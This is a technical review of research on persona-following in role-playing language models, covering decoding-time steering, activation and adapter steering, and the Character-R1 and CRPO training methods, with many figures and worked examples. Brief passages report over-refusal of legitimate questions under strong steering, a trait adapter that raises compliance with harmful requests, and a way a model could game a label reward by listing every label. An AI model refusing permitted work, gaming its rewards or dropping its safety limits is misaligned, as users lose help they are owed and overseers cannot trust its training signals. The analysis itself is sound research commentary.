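Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation*, keep the text profile and strengthen whichever attributes matter most at the moment. An attribute here is one item in the profile, such as "Blunt". Their method, Persona Dynamic Decoding, works in five steps:

1. The model writes a draft reply, G, from the full prompt, T, which contains the profile, the conversation and the user's message.
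2. The program removes one attribute at a time and calculates how much less likely the draft becomes. If Tᵢ is the prompt without attribute i, the importance of that attribute is Iᵢ = log [Pr(G | T) / Pr(G | Tᵢ)].
3. It keeps the two attributes with the highest importance.
4. The model starts the reply again. For each possible next token, the program compares the token's probability with and without each attribute. The logarithm of that ratio, added to the same figure for the previous token, is the attribute's reward, rᵢ.
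5. The program combines the rewards and adjusts the token's probability:

R = (I₁r₁ + I₂r₂) / √(r₁² + r₂²)

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(R / β)

The constant β controls the strength of the adjustment, and Liu and colleagues set it to 1. The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks Hester to hold the boat, and the draft reply is "No. River won't wait." If that reply is four times as likely with "Blunt" in the profile as without it, the importance of "Blunt" is log 4, or about 1.4. Removing her age probably doesn't change the reply's likelihood, so the importance of her age is about 0.

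As an example of the last step, suppose two attributes have importances of 1.2 and 0.5. A token with rewards of 0.3 and 0.4 gets R = 1.12, which multiplies its probability by about 3.1 before rescaling. A token with rewards of −0.3 and 0.4 gets R = −0.32, which multiplies it by about 0.73. Dividing by the square root still gives the more important attribute more influence, because R is highest when the rewards are in the same proportion as the importances. But the division also removes the size of the rewards. Rewards of 0.003 and 0.004 would produce the same R as 0.3 and 0.4, so a token that has almost nothing to do with either attribute can get a large boost.

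The method scores only slightly better than the baseline of putting the whole profile in the prompt. On CharacterEval, a Chinese test set, the average score rose from 2.83 to 2.85 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.62 to 2.81 for Llama-3-8B. For Qwen, GPT-4o preferred the method's replies in 49% of comparisons and the baseline replies in 39%. Llama's score for speaking in line with the persona rose from 2.53 to 2.96, but its score for showing the character's knowledge fell from 2.53 to 2.39, possibly because strengthening the two most important attributes weakens the effect of the rest of the profile.

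Removing attributes one at a time works poorly when they overlap. Hester's profile describes her as blunt and as speaking in short sentences. If the program removes only one of these attributes, the curt draft remains almost as likely because of the other, so both can look unimportant even though bluntness is central to her.

The calculation also relies on the draft being reasonably good. If the draft is chatty, removing "Blunt" may make the draft more likely, which gives the attribute a negative importance. The program would then ignore the attribute that the model had neglected. When Liu and colleagues tested deliberately worse drafts, about four of the top five attributes stayed the same. This suggests that ordinary lapses in quality matter little, but it is less reassuring about a trait that the model habitually misses.

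Persona Dynamic Decoding chooses the attributes itself, so the author cannot use it to strengthen a particular one. Character-R1 also leaves the choice to the model, but trains it to name its focus in words. Adding more attributes doesn't solve this, since each one requires another calculation at every token, and Liu and colleagues found that too many made the replies worse.

### One dial for the whole prompt

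Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, give developers a setting they can turn by hand, but it applies to the entire system prompt. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score. The researchers calculate the scores twice, once with the chosen prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant", and exaggerate the difference:

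new score = z_chosen + α (z_chosen − z_default)

At α = 0, the model behaves as usual. Suppose that "Certainly" and "Don't" both score 2 with Hester's profile, so she is equally likely to begin with either. With the default prompt, "Certainly" scores 3 and "Don't" scores 1. At α = 1, their scores become 1 and 3, which makes "Don't" about seven times as likely as "Certainly".

This helps most when a persona conflicts with the model's tendency to be helpful. When told to play a student who is bad at mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B still got 91% of the problems right. Its accuracy fell to 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2, making its portrayal of a weak student much more convincing. The same adjustment might help a character from the past withhold modern knowledge. It also reduced the average error in reading level from 3.4 school grades to 1.8 when the model wrote as people of different ages.

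High settings have substantial side effects. When Dong and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to play a good student, its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 65.5% at α = 2. In another test, the model had to answer questions in its assigned field and refuse all others. Its refusal rate for ordinary off-topic questions rose from 18% to 81%, but its acceptance rate for questions in its field fell from 99% to 44%. The researchers write that acceptance remained stable, which their figures contradict. They recommend starting with α between 0.5 and 1.

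The dial would strengthen Hester's bluntness, short sentences and ignorance of telephones all at once. A more specific comparison might separate them. In the off-topic test, Dong and colleagues replaced the default prompt with one describing an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. At α = 2, Llama then accepted 97% of legitimate questions and refused 55% of ordinary off-topic ones. The gain in refusals was smaller, but there was almost no loss elsewhere.

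By the same logic, a developer could compare Hester's profile with a copy that changes only "blunt" to "gentle". The difference between the two sets of scores should then come mainly from her manner. Dong and colleagues did not test this on characters. The technique for immoral characters in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* comes closer to this, since it strengthens selected parts of the profile instead of the whole prompt.

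### Adding traits inside the network

Activation steering changes the hidden states that a model's layers compute while it writes. Researchers collect replies that show a trait and replies that don't, average the hidden states for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, v. They then add a multiple of it to the hidden state, h:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

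Another approach adds small sets of weights, called low-rank adapters, to the model's own. If W is one of the model's tables of weights and ΔW is the adapter's contribution, the combined weights are

W′ = W + sΔW

where s sets the strength. "Low-rank" means that ΔW is the product of two much smaller tables, which makes it cheap to train and store. An adapter does need training, but a developer can train one for a trait and reuse it for any character.

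*Persona Cartography* (2026) applies this to the Big Five personality traits. The researchers trained adapters to raise or lower each trait in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Increasing an adapter's strength changed its trait fairly steadily, and the effects of several adapters roughly added up. When they combined an adapter for low conscientiousness with one for high extraversion, each of those traits ended up close to the level its adapter produced alone, but the other three traits were harder to predict.

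Adapters with additive effects do not necessarily control traits separately, because their side effects add up too. Suppose an extraversion adapter raises extraversion by 1 point and agreeableness by 0.3. If the effects are predictable, a developer can cancel the extra 0.3 by setting an agreeableness adapter to −0.3, provided that this adapter has no significant side effects of its own.

Each adapter also changed traits other than its own. Even a control adapter, trained to leave all five traits alone, changed how often Llama-3.1-8B wrongly apologised for a correct answer almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. The low-agreeableness adapter made the same model more likely to comply with harmful requests. An author who used it to make Hester less agreeable might therefore weaken the content boundary, even though her profile contains nothing dangerous.

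The experiments mainly changed the models' default assistant personality, so they do not show how the adapters would interact with a character's profile. Under Character-R1's definitions, personality traits belong to Knowledge, so the five traits cover only parts of one focus dimension.

Other researchers have built similar controls from steering vectors. *PERSONA* (2026) adds, subtracts and scales vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait, and *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) lets users set several traits at once. The vectors in *PERSONA* are orthogonal, so adding one to the model's internal state doesn't move that state along any of the others. Their effects may still overlap, because later layers process the altered state as a whole.

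Some traits may move together because the model represents them along shared components. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) analyses how a model represents 385 trait scales and finds that much of the variation lies along two components, social warmth and intellectual competence. If gentleness and affection both lie partly along the warmth component, a vector that makes Hester gentler will tend to make her fonder of her passengers too. That would resemble the overlap between Style and Empathetic in her rewritten replies.

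### Where to steer

Strong steering can also make the text incoherent. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found that coherence dropped sharply when they steered models towards unusual personas. For five of the six personas, scores on a general knowledge test changed by no more than 0.5% even when the writing had stopped making sense, so a developer who checked only that test would miss the problem.

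Researchers usually add a steering vector to the residual stream, the running total of what the layers have computed so far. Izawa and colleagues suspected that adding it there amplifies a lot of unrelated information. They traced the personas to a few attention heads, components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, three heads in a single layer contributed most. Switching off the heads with the largest contributions weakened the personas without reducing coherence or general knowledge.

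To compare steering locations, the researchers measured how strongly a model could show a trait, out of 100, while its coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humor in Qwen, steering the three heads scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream in the usual place. Steering the heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons across both models. Larger models may be harder to steer this way, since the two larger models that Izawa and colleagues examined had such heads in several layers.

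The researchers call these "Style Modulation Heads", but the heads control more than Style. The same three heads mattered for all six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and chronically helpless. Which trait changes must therefore depend on the direction of the push, not the choice of heads. The researchers also scored only the intended trait and coherence, so the comparison can't show whether a more humorous model becomes more sycophantic.

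*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports a side effect on style. The researchers had three models play up to 275 roles and found that the main difference between the resulting hidden states was how far each was from the default assistant. Pushing a model slightly away from the assistant made it more likely to fully adopt a role. Pushing it further often produced a mystical, theatrical way of speaking. A developer who pushed a model away from the assistant to make Hester the ferrywoman more committed to her role might also make her speak in this style.

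Lu and colleagues also developed activation capping, which adjusts the hidden state only when it moves outside a normal range along this direction. It reduced harmful replies in conversations where the assistant persona drifted. But the range is based on the assistant, so the cap could pull a role-played character back towards sounding like the assistant.

### Traits that depend on the situation

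Another problem with a fixed setting is that people don't show every trait all the time. Hester might be patient with a lost child and harsh with a man who won't pay. In *Trait Activation in Silicon*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) train two adapters for each trait, one for each direction, and use a separate module to adjust their strength to the situation. They argue that alignment training causes "Personality Inertia", in which a model remains a polite assistant even when its character is under pressure. They report that their system portrays both fixed traits and changes between situations better than earlier methods.

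This makes characters more plausible but makes it harder to test whether each dimension can be controlled separately. If Hester becomes harsher when a passenger refuses to pay, her kindness score falls even though her author hasn't changed any settings. A fair test would replay the same scene with one setting changed.

### Dimensions without a control

Researchers can already study a wide range of traits inside a network. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53, including evil, sycophancy, hallucination and the Big Five, as well as traits relevant to clinicians and primary schools. But most of these are general tendencies, and few correspond closely to a focus dimension. The table lists the closest control for each dimension among the decoding and network methods described above.

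| Focus dimension | Closest control | What it leaves unset |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Adapters for the Big Five | Individual facts, such as the fare |
| Style | Steering towards humour or passion | Specific habits, such as never asking questions |
| Worldview | None of its own; prompt strength can help a model withhold knowledge | The date at which a character's knowledge stops |
| Emotion | An adapter for neuroticism, which affects frustration | A passing mood with a cause in the conversation |
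| Empathetic | An adapter for agreeableness | Warmth without added sycophancy |
| Engagement | None | Interest without pressure to stay |
| Human_Like | None | Natural wording that still suits the character |
| Extension | Steering towards or away from hallucination | Whether an invention fits the profile |
| Memory | None | Which earlier remark to recall |
| Safety | Steering away from evil | A content boundary that leaves a villain's morals intact |

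*Persona Cartography* identifies a trait close to Engagement, which it calls initiative. The researchers found it by analysing conversations instead of starting from human psychology, and trained adapters to raise and lower it. Both adapters made the model less cautious about uncertain claims. Making a character take the lead more often could therefore make it less reliable, and turning the trait down would not fix that.

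Codified profiles could fill some of the gaps, since an author can write a rule for almost anything, such as one that stops Hester from introducing a new topic after a user says goodnight. Memory is harder to turn into a setting. A steering vector prepared before the conversation might make a model rely more on earlier messages, but it cannot contain details Hester invents during the conversation, such as her sister's name.

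## Training a model to name its focus before it replies

A label the model writes during the conversation can refer to details that a setting fixed in advance could not include, such as the name of a sister Hester has just invented. Character-R1, which Tang and colleagues released in January 2026, trains a model to write such labels in a monologue before each reply.

### Why reasoning can hurt a character

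Ordinary step-by-step reasoning before a reply often makes a model worse at staying in character. Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, compared 17 models with and without such reasoning on six role-play benchmarks. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on two. Models built for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, also did poorly.

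To find out why, the researchers examined cases where reasoning had lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score. They identified two causes, which *Thinking in Character* also describes. In attention diversion, the model attends to the problem instead of its role. In style drift, the formal, orderly language of reasoning replaces the character's own. If a user asks whether the ferry can cross a flooded river, the model might reason about the depth, the wind and the strength of the rope, then have Hester say, "Given current conditions, I would advise waiting," when she should say, "No. Wait."

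Feng and colleagues' example is less clear. Someone tells Jack Sparrow, the film pirate, that his boat has been stolen. Without reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo has him insist that it is only "temporarily misplaced". With reasoning, it has him say he will steal it back. Sparrow might well say either line, though the first is funnier.

Reasoning designed for role-play can help, at least in larger models. In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed models to consider what the other speaker wants, how the character feels about it, and what the character would try to achieve. These instructions raised the CharacterBench average of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by 4.2%, but lowered that of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 3.77 to 3.68. The researchers found that models smaller than these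 struggled to follow the instructions. Character-R1 uses models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so it has to train them to reason about a character.

### The prompt and its three rewards

The Character-R1 prompt begins with the character's profile. It then tells the model that its monologue can include a "tool" with two fields, `focus` for the label and `focus_attr` for the focus attribute. If a user asks Hester about booking by phone, a suitable entry would be Worldview, with the attribute "has never heard of telephones". The tool is only a text format, so it doesn't look anything up or change any settings.

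During training, the model makes several attempts at the same sample, and a program gives each attempt three rewards:

1. The label reward is 1 if the model's label exactly matches the one in the dataset, and 0 if it does not.
2. The attribute reward measures how many words the model's attribute shares with the dataset's.
3. The reference reward measures how many words the reply shares with the dataset's reference reply.

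All three are verifiable rewards, but their rules check only whether the output resembles the dataset, not whether the reply is good.

Tang and colleagues don't explain how the exact match works when the model lists several labels. Each CharacterBench sample tests one dimension, yet the trained model lists six labels in one of their examples. If the whole list has to match, the model would get no reward for a list with extra labels. If one correct label is enough, the model could get the reward every time by listing all ten.

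The attribute reward uses BLEU-1, a measure that researchers originally developed for machine translation:

BLEU-1 = B × (matching words / words the model wrote)

B is a penalty for short answers. It equals 1 if the model's text is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c is the number the model wrote. Suppose the dataset's attribute is "direct and honest":

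| Model's attribute | Matching words | B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "direct and honest" | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| "direct and dishonest" | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "neither direct nor honest" | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "frank and open" | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "honest" | 1 of 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| "frank" | 0 of 1 | 0.14 | 0 |

"Frank" earns nothing, even though it means almost the same as the reference. "Frank and open" earns a third of the maximum because it shares the word "and" with the reference, and "neither direct nor honest" earns half despite meaning the opposite. A model trained on this reward learns the dataset's vocabulary but doesn't necessarily learn what matters in the conversation.

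Tang and colleagues acknowledge that matching rules miss the subtler parts of psychological reasoning. They suggest training a separate model to judge the monologue, but warn that this would bring its own alignment problems. Another option is to reward only what a rule can check well. In *VeriRole*, a related method, the model first extracts definite cues from the context, and the reward depends on those cues. This should suit facts better than manner, because a rule can check whether Hester's fare is twopence more easily than it can recognize the many ways to describe her bluntness.

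### From rewards to training

The three rewards vary by different amounts. The label reward jumps between 0 and 1, while word overlap between two replies may only range from 0.1 to 0.3. Without an adjustment, the label reward could drown out the others. Tang and colleagues therefore normalise each reward using its running average, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely it varies:

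normalised reward = (reward − μ) / σ

They keep separate figures for different kinds of character, since a reward may vary more for some than for others. Most characters have too few samples for figures of their own, so the researchers convert the profiles to embeddings and sort them into seven groups of similar characters. The program then combines the normalised rewards:

R = 0.4 × label + 0.2 × attribute + 0.2 × reference

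Next comes the group-relative advantage, which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same sample:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average of R) / standard deviation of R

The training procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A small penalty limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour.

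All the attempts at a sample involve the same character, so μ cancels out when the program subtracts the average of R. Only the division by σ still matters, and it changes how much each reward counts. If σ is 0.5 for the label, 0.2 for the attribute and 0.1 for the reference reply, the effective weights are 0.8, 1 and 2. Four attempts might then score as follows, leaving out μ:

| Attempt | Label | Attribute | Reference | Combined | Advantage |
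|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 | +1.18 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.4 | +0.78 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.78 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.18 |

Attempt 1 has the reply least like the reference but the highest advantage, because its label and attribute are good. Attempts 2 and 3 could contain the same reply, yet training would encourage one and discourage the other. The advantage applies to every token of an attempt, including the reply, so a reply gets credit for the correct label before it. None of the three rewards measures whether the reply follows from the label.

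### Results on CharacterBench

Tang and colleagues trained on 650 random samples from CharacterBench. Most of the specialised role-play models they compared against were trained on 30,000 to 270,000 samples. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores before training, after training with the full method, and after training without the focus reward.

| Test | Before | Full method | Without focus reward |
|---|---|---|---|
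| Memory consistency | 3.938 | 4.444 | 4.225 |
| Fact accuracy | 2.356 | 2.688 | 2.419 |
| Boundary consistency | 3.800 | 4.017 | 3.883 |
| Attribute consistency (bot) | 4.631 | 4.544 | 4.694 |
| Attribute consistency (human) | 4.275 | 4.381 | 4.344 |
| Behaviour consistency (bot) | 3.856 | 3.956 | 3.838 |
| Behaviour consistency (human) | 3.233 | 3.317 | 3.267 |
| Emotional self-regulation | 3.238 | 3.463 | 3.388 |
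| Empathetic responsiveness | 3.097 | 3.072 | 3.147 |
| Morality stability | 4.918 | 4.925 | 4.938 |
| Morality robustness | 4.861 | 4.861 | 4.924 |
| Human-likeness | 3.120 | 3.030 | 2.965 |
| Engagement | 3.120 | 3.115 | 3.075 |
| Average | 3.726 | 3.832 | 3.777 |

The average of 3.832 is higher than Gemini 3 Pro's (3.787) and just below Claude 4 Opus's (3.866), though the study did not train those two models on the benchmark's samples. Memory consistency and fact accuracy account for more than half of the net gain.

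Scores fell slightly for attribute consistency on model-written questions, empathetic responsiveness, human-likeness and engagement. The falls are at most 0.09 points and could be chance. Still, training the model to use its Empathetic, Human_Like and Engagement labels did not raise the corresponding scores.

About half of the overall gain remains without the focus reward. The reward adds the other half, mainly by raising scores for memory, facts and the limits of the character's world. But attribute consistency on model-written questions, empathy and both morality scores are higher without it. The first two rise above their original levels without the reward and fall below them with it, which suggests that the reward interferes with them. Repeated training runs would show whether this pattern is real.

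Llama-3.2-3B's average score rose from 3.681 to 3.800, and only its engagement score fell, from 3.320 to 2.970. When Tang and colleagues later applied the method to Qwen3-8B for the CRPO study, the average rose from 3.701 to 3.878, but engagement fell from 3.270 to 3.090 and human-likeness from 3.445 to 3.145. Engagement fell in all three models, though only marginally in Qwen2.5-7B. One possible reason is that imitating reference replies favours safe wording over anything that might surprise the user.

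### Xiaoming's six labels

The conversation with Xiaoming, the sweet-potato seller, shows the labels in use. After she has said that she has no holidays, the user asks about her free time. The model's monologue contains only six labels and their attributes, and she then replies, "I have to take care of my business, it's not that flexible."

| Label | Attribute | Does it show in the reply? |
|---|---|---|
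| Emotion | Unwilling to explain | Barely: the reply is short, but it is an explanation |
| Engagement | Encourage user to continue | No: she asks nothing and offers no new topic |
| Style | Direct and honest | Yes |
| Memory | User's question about time | Partly: she answers it, but doesn't mention her lack of holidays |
| Human_Like | Natural conversation | Yes |
| Empathetic | Understanding and supportive | No: she corrects the user without offering support |

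Only two of the six attributes clearly match the reply, and both would fit many other replies. "Encourage user to continue" and "natural conversation" just restate the definitions of their labels. Some of the attributes also conflict, since someone unwilling to explain would be unlikely to want more questions. The model also omits Knowledge, although the character's answer is based mainly on her work as a street seller.

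The dataset's reference reply predicts her words better than the labels do. Her reply and the reference both contain the phrase "I have to take care of my business". Her reply has a BLEU-1 score of 0.34 against the reference, compared with 0.18 for the reply from RoleMRC, another role-play model. Training to resemble reference replies could therefore have produced her answer without the labels.

The later comparison on Qwen3-8B suggests the same conclusion. The Character-R1 model, which uses eight labels, has Xiaoming say that she has to work every day to support herself. A model trained with GSPO, a general reinforcement learning method, uses no labels and has her say that she has to work every day to support her family. RoleMRC, which also doesn't use the labels, gives exactly the same answer as the GSPO model. The GSPO model also has a slightly higher CharacterBench average than the Character-R1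 model (3.894 versus 3.878).

A single question can't show that labels never matter, especially one with so few sensible answers. Hester's booking question would be a better test, because the answer should be very different depending on whether the model detects the Worldview problem.

### Whether the labels steer the reply

The labels could affect the reply, because a model computes each token from all the text before it, including its own monologue. But the model could also choose its reply based on the profile and conversation, and write labels that have little to do with that choice. A developer who wants to use the labels as controls needs to know which happens.

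Rewarding labels during training improves the average by 0.055 points compared with training without the focus reward, but this does not show whether writing the labels improves the replies. The reward may have taught the model to pay more attention to the profile and conversation in general, in which case it might reply just as well without writing any labels. Tang and colleagues could check this by removing the monologue from the trained model and testing it again.

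Xu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their own method, training Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning with and without a written monologue. The monologue covers the speaker's intentions and the character's feelings and goals, but does not use focus labels.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | CharacterBench | CoSER | CharacterEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.64 | 41.31 | 3.09 |
| Trained without a monologue | 3.73 | 44.65 | 3.16 |
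| Trained with a monologue | 3.75 | 47.74 | 3.33 |

On CharacterBench, the model got most of the gain without writing any reasoning. The monologue made more difference on CoSER, where characters act out whole scenes, and on CharacterEval. Reasoning may matter more in a long scene than in a single reply to a pointed question, which would make CharacterBench a poor test of the effect of labels.

The plots of hidden states are weaker evidence, because a model can represent a label distinctly and still not use it when writing the reply. Training evidently did change how the model represents the Safety, Emotion and Empathetic scenarios, since their clusters are not visible in the untrained models.

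Judge models can check whether the reasoning and the reply agree. Xu and colleagues include this agreement in their training reward. *ArcANE* (2026), a benchmark for characters who change over the course of a story, has a judge check whether a fixed piece of reference reasoning would plausibly lead to the character's action, and whether the model's own reasoning and action agree. Such checks would catch Xiaoming's "understanding and supportive". But agreement does not prove that the reasoning caused the reply. If Hester's profile calls her blunt, the profile may lead the model to write both "blunt" in the monologue and a blunt reply.

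A direct test of whether the labels steer the reply would change a label and leave everything else alone. If Hester's monologue contains Style with the attribute "blunt", a researcher could replace "blunt" with "apologetic", have the model continue from there, and repeat this many times. If the replies become apologetic while the fare stays at twopence, the label steers her style without changing her knowledge. If they stay blunt, the label accompanies the reply without steering it. The researcher would need to make some edits that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "blunt" with "curt", to see how much the replies vary anyway. The test would also show whether an author could use the labels as controls. Tang and colleagues did not run it for Character-R1.

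### Training and testing on the same benchmark

Another objection to the results is that the training labels, the reference replies and the test questions all come from CharacterBench. CharacterJudge, which gives the scores, was also trained on human ratings of the benchmark's replies. A model could score higher by learning what this benchmark rewards without getting better at role-play in general. Tang and colleagues do not say whether they excluded the 650 training samples from the test.

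Cake's answer about her original ingredients strengthens this objection. The model in the Character-R1 study and two of the models in the CRPO study all produced the description "a fresh cream fruit cake, freshly baked and most delicious", though nothing in her profile or the conversation supports it. The reference reply contains the first part of this phrase but not the second. Three models are unlikely to produce the same wording independently, so the training data probably included another sample about Cake, or a different version of this one. The detail that Tang and colleagues praise may therefore have come from training.

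Xu and colleagues show that such overlap can be misleading. A version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on CoSER's dialogues scored 49.03 on the CoSER benchmark, above the original model's 41.31, but it scored 3.50 on CharacterBench, below the original's 3.64.

Some Character-R1 results suggest that overlap is not the whole explanation. Supervised fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's CharacterBench average to 3.589. If that training used the same samples, seeing them was not enough to raise the score. The researchers also trained a model only on English samples, and it still did well on the Chinese part of the benchmark. It could not have done this by repeating English phrases, although the characters and question types may have been familiar.

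The best evidence against the objection comes from SocialBench, which Tang and colleagues did not use for training. Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 0.727 to 0.769, higher than that of any specialised role-play model in the comparison. Its score for remembering long conversations rose from 0.752 to 0.841, and its memory also improved on CharacterBench. Its score for understanding a speaker's state of mind rose from 0.308 to 0.433, while its scores for knowledge and style hardly changed.

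The gains were smaller for the other models. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 0.633 to 0.645, but its score for understanding a speaker's state of mind fell from 0.354 to 0.267. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.769 to 0.775, while plain GRPO reached 0.776. SocialBench is also mostly multiple choice. Its memory tests require a written answer, but according to Feng and colleagues, a program checks it for an exact match. These results support the claim that Character-R1 improves memory beyond its own benchmark, but they provide little evidence about voice or mood in written dialogue.

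In the human evaluation, four graduate students held four-turn written conversations with 20 characters, using five models, and then compared the 100 conversations without knowing which model had produced each. Tang and colleagues report that Character-R1 was among the best. But the characters came from CharacterBench, and a model won a comparison only if it was better at both knowledge and style. A model with a much better voice and slightly worse knowledge would not win, so the results cannot show which of the two dimensions improved.

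## How mixed dimensions interfere in training

Character-R1's training combines the scores for the label, the attribute and the reply into one number, so a good score on one can make up for a poor score on another. Similarly, when developers train several dimensions at once, training can encourage a reply whose voice has got worse if the character's facts have improved enough to raise the total.

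### How a flat reply wins

Suppose a user asks Hester Pell when the next boat leaves and what it costs, and the model makes four attempts at a reply. Each attempt gets two invented scores, one for how well it handles the question (the task) and one for how much it sounds like her (the style).

| | Reply | Task | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The next ferry departs at six o'clock and the fare is twopence. Is there anything else I can help you with?" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
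| B | "The next boat will be leaving at six, and the fare is only twopence." | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | "I would be happy to help, but I do not have the timetable." | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| D | "The next boat will be leaving at nine, and the fare is a shilling." | 0.2 | 0.2 |

None of these sounds like Hester, who would say, "Six. Twopence." In ordinary GRPO, the program adds the two scores and compares each total with the rest of the group. The totals are 1.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4, with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Reply A therefore gets (1.0 − 0.7) / 0.3 = +1, and training makes it more likely. B also gets +1, so it gets no extra credit for its slightly better voice. Over many such questions, this can cause style collapse.

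Adding the scores before normalising them discards information about how each total arose, as *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves mathematically. It can also amplify noise, as *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes. If one reply scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two dimensions and another scores 0.1 and 0.91, their totals are 1.00 and 1.01. Normalising the totals turns this trivial difference into −1 and +1.

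As a general remedy, *GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward within the group before adding them. With weights of 0.55 for task and 0.45 for style, B now gets +0.90 and A gets +0.18. The better voice counts, but training still encourages A because the program compares A's style only with that of three other flat replies.

The program could instead compare style with Hester's own past. Suppose her earlier replies averaged 0.6 for style, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A's style advantage is then (0.1 − 0.6) / 0.2 = −2.5. Its task advantage is still (0.9 − 0.55) / 0.304 = +1.15, so the combined figure is

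0.55 × 1.15 + 0.45 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.49

| Reply | Scores added, then normalised | Each score normalised within the group | Style normalised against Hester's past |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | +0.18 | −0.49 |
| B | +1.00 | +0.90 | −0.45 |
| C | −1.00 | −0.90 | −1.58 |
| D | −1.00 | −0.18 | −1.53 |

If the program applied the weights to the raw scores and then normalised the totals, A would still get about +1.03, so the weights do not make A's score negative. With the historical comparison, training discourages all four replies. This is reasonable, but it gives the model nothing to imitate, so the model still has to produce a Hester-like reply by chance before training can encourage one.

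### Separate streams in CRPO

CRPO, which Tang and colleagues released in May 2026, uses this historical comparison. It calculates a task advantage within the group and a style advantage against a running average for the character, then combines them using a balance the paper lists as 0.55. The researchers argue that questions vary in difficulty, so the model should get credit for the best available answer to a hard one, whereas a character's style should meet the same standard every time. This suits a dense trait such as Hester's short sentences, but it suits a catchphrase less well because a reply with no opportunity to use it would fall below the average.

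CRPO reuses Character-R1's rewards, but the paper does not explicitly say which reward goes into which stream. It describes the focus reward as a check on an objective fact and the reference reward as a guide towards the target style. This suggests that the label and attribute rewards form the task stream, and word overlap with the reference reply forms the style stream.

The names "task score" and "style score" may therefore be imprecise. Writing the correct Style label could raise the task score, and repeating the reference reply's facts could raise the style score. A short reply such as "Six. Twopence." could get a low style score just because the reference reply is longer. CRPO therefore separates two measurements, but most of the ten focus dimensions still share a stream with others.

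The historical average has weaknesses too. It follows the model's recent replies, so if Hester's voice fades slowly, the average falls as well. Tang and colleagues also train on only 650 samples, drawn at random from a benchmark of 3,956 characters. Unless the program pools similar characters, as Character-R1 does, most characters' history would consist of repeated attempts at one or two questions.

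CRPO also adapts a constraint to each character, by setting a separate target for how far the model may move from its original behaviour:

target for character c = base target × (H_c / H_all)

H_c is the original model's average entropy, or uncertainty about its next token, on that character's dialogue, and H_all is the average across characters. The program keeps the ratio H_c/H_all within fixed limits. With the paper's base target of 0.1, a character with a ratio of 1.5 would get a target of 0.15, if 1.5 is within those limits. GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model grows when the model exceeds its target and shrinks when it stays below. This lets the model change more for characters with less predictable dialogue, on the assumption that they are harder to learn.

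A related adjustment reduces the weight of replies that the model cannot easily distinguish from generic ones. It multiplies the advantage by 1 − γH, where H measures this uncertainty. The paper lists an "Entropy Suppress" setting of 0.02. If this is γ, the adjustment reduces the advantage by at most 2%, which is unlikely to matter.

The remaining part of CRPO is a negative example. The program removes the profile, has the model answer as itself, and adds this generic reply to the group. The reply's low style score should train the model to avoid sounding generic. In the researchers' tests, adding one such reply worked best, and adding more lowered the results slightly.

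As the paper describes this step, the program normalises the style scores again within the group. Read literally, this cancels the comparison with the character's past, because subtracting the same number from every score and dividing by another doesn't change how the replies compare with one another. A would return to +0.18. The generic reply would then raise A further by lowering the group's average. If it scored 0 for style and 0.55 for task, A would get about +0.59. It is unclear from the formulas alone whether the program that produced the results worked this way.

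### What CRPO improved

The table shows CharacterBench results for Qwen3-8B, including the replaced-behaviour test.

| Training | Average | Replaced behaviour | Human-likeness | Engagement | Morality robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.701 | 3.692 | 3.445 | 3.270 | 4.684 |
| GRPO | 3.829 | 3.617 | 3.405 | 3.295 | 4.861 |
| GDPO | 3.860 | 3.367 | 3.100 | 3.090 | 4.785 |
| Character-R1 | 3.878 | 3.442 | 3.145 | 3.090 | 4.785 |
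| CRPO | 4.043 | 3.717 | 3.300 | 3.130 | 4.659 |
| CRPO without separate streams | 3.811 | 3.775 | 3.010 | 2.915 | 4.697 |
| CRPO without adapted constraints | 3.962 | 3.717 | 3.015 | 3.110 | 4.635 |
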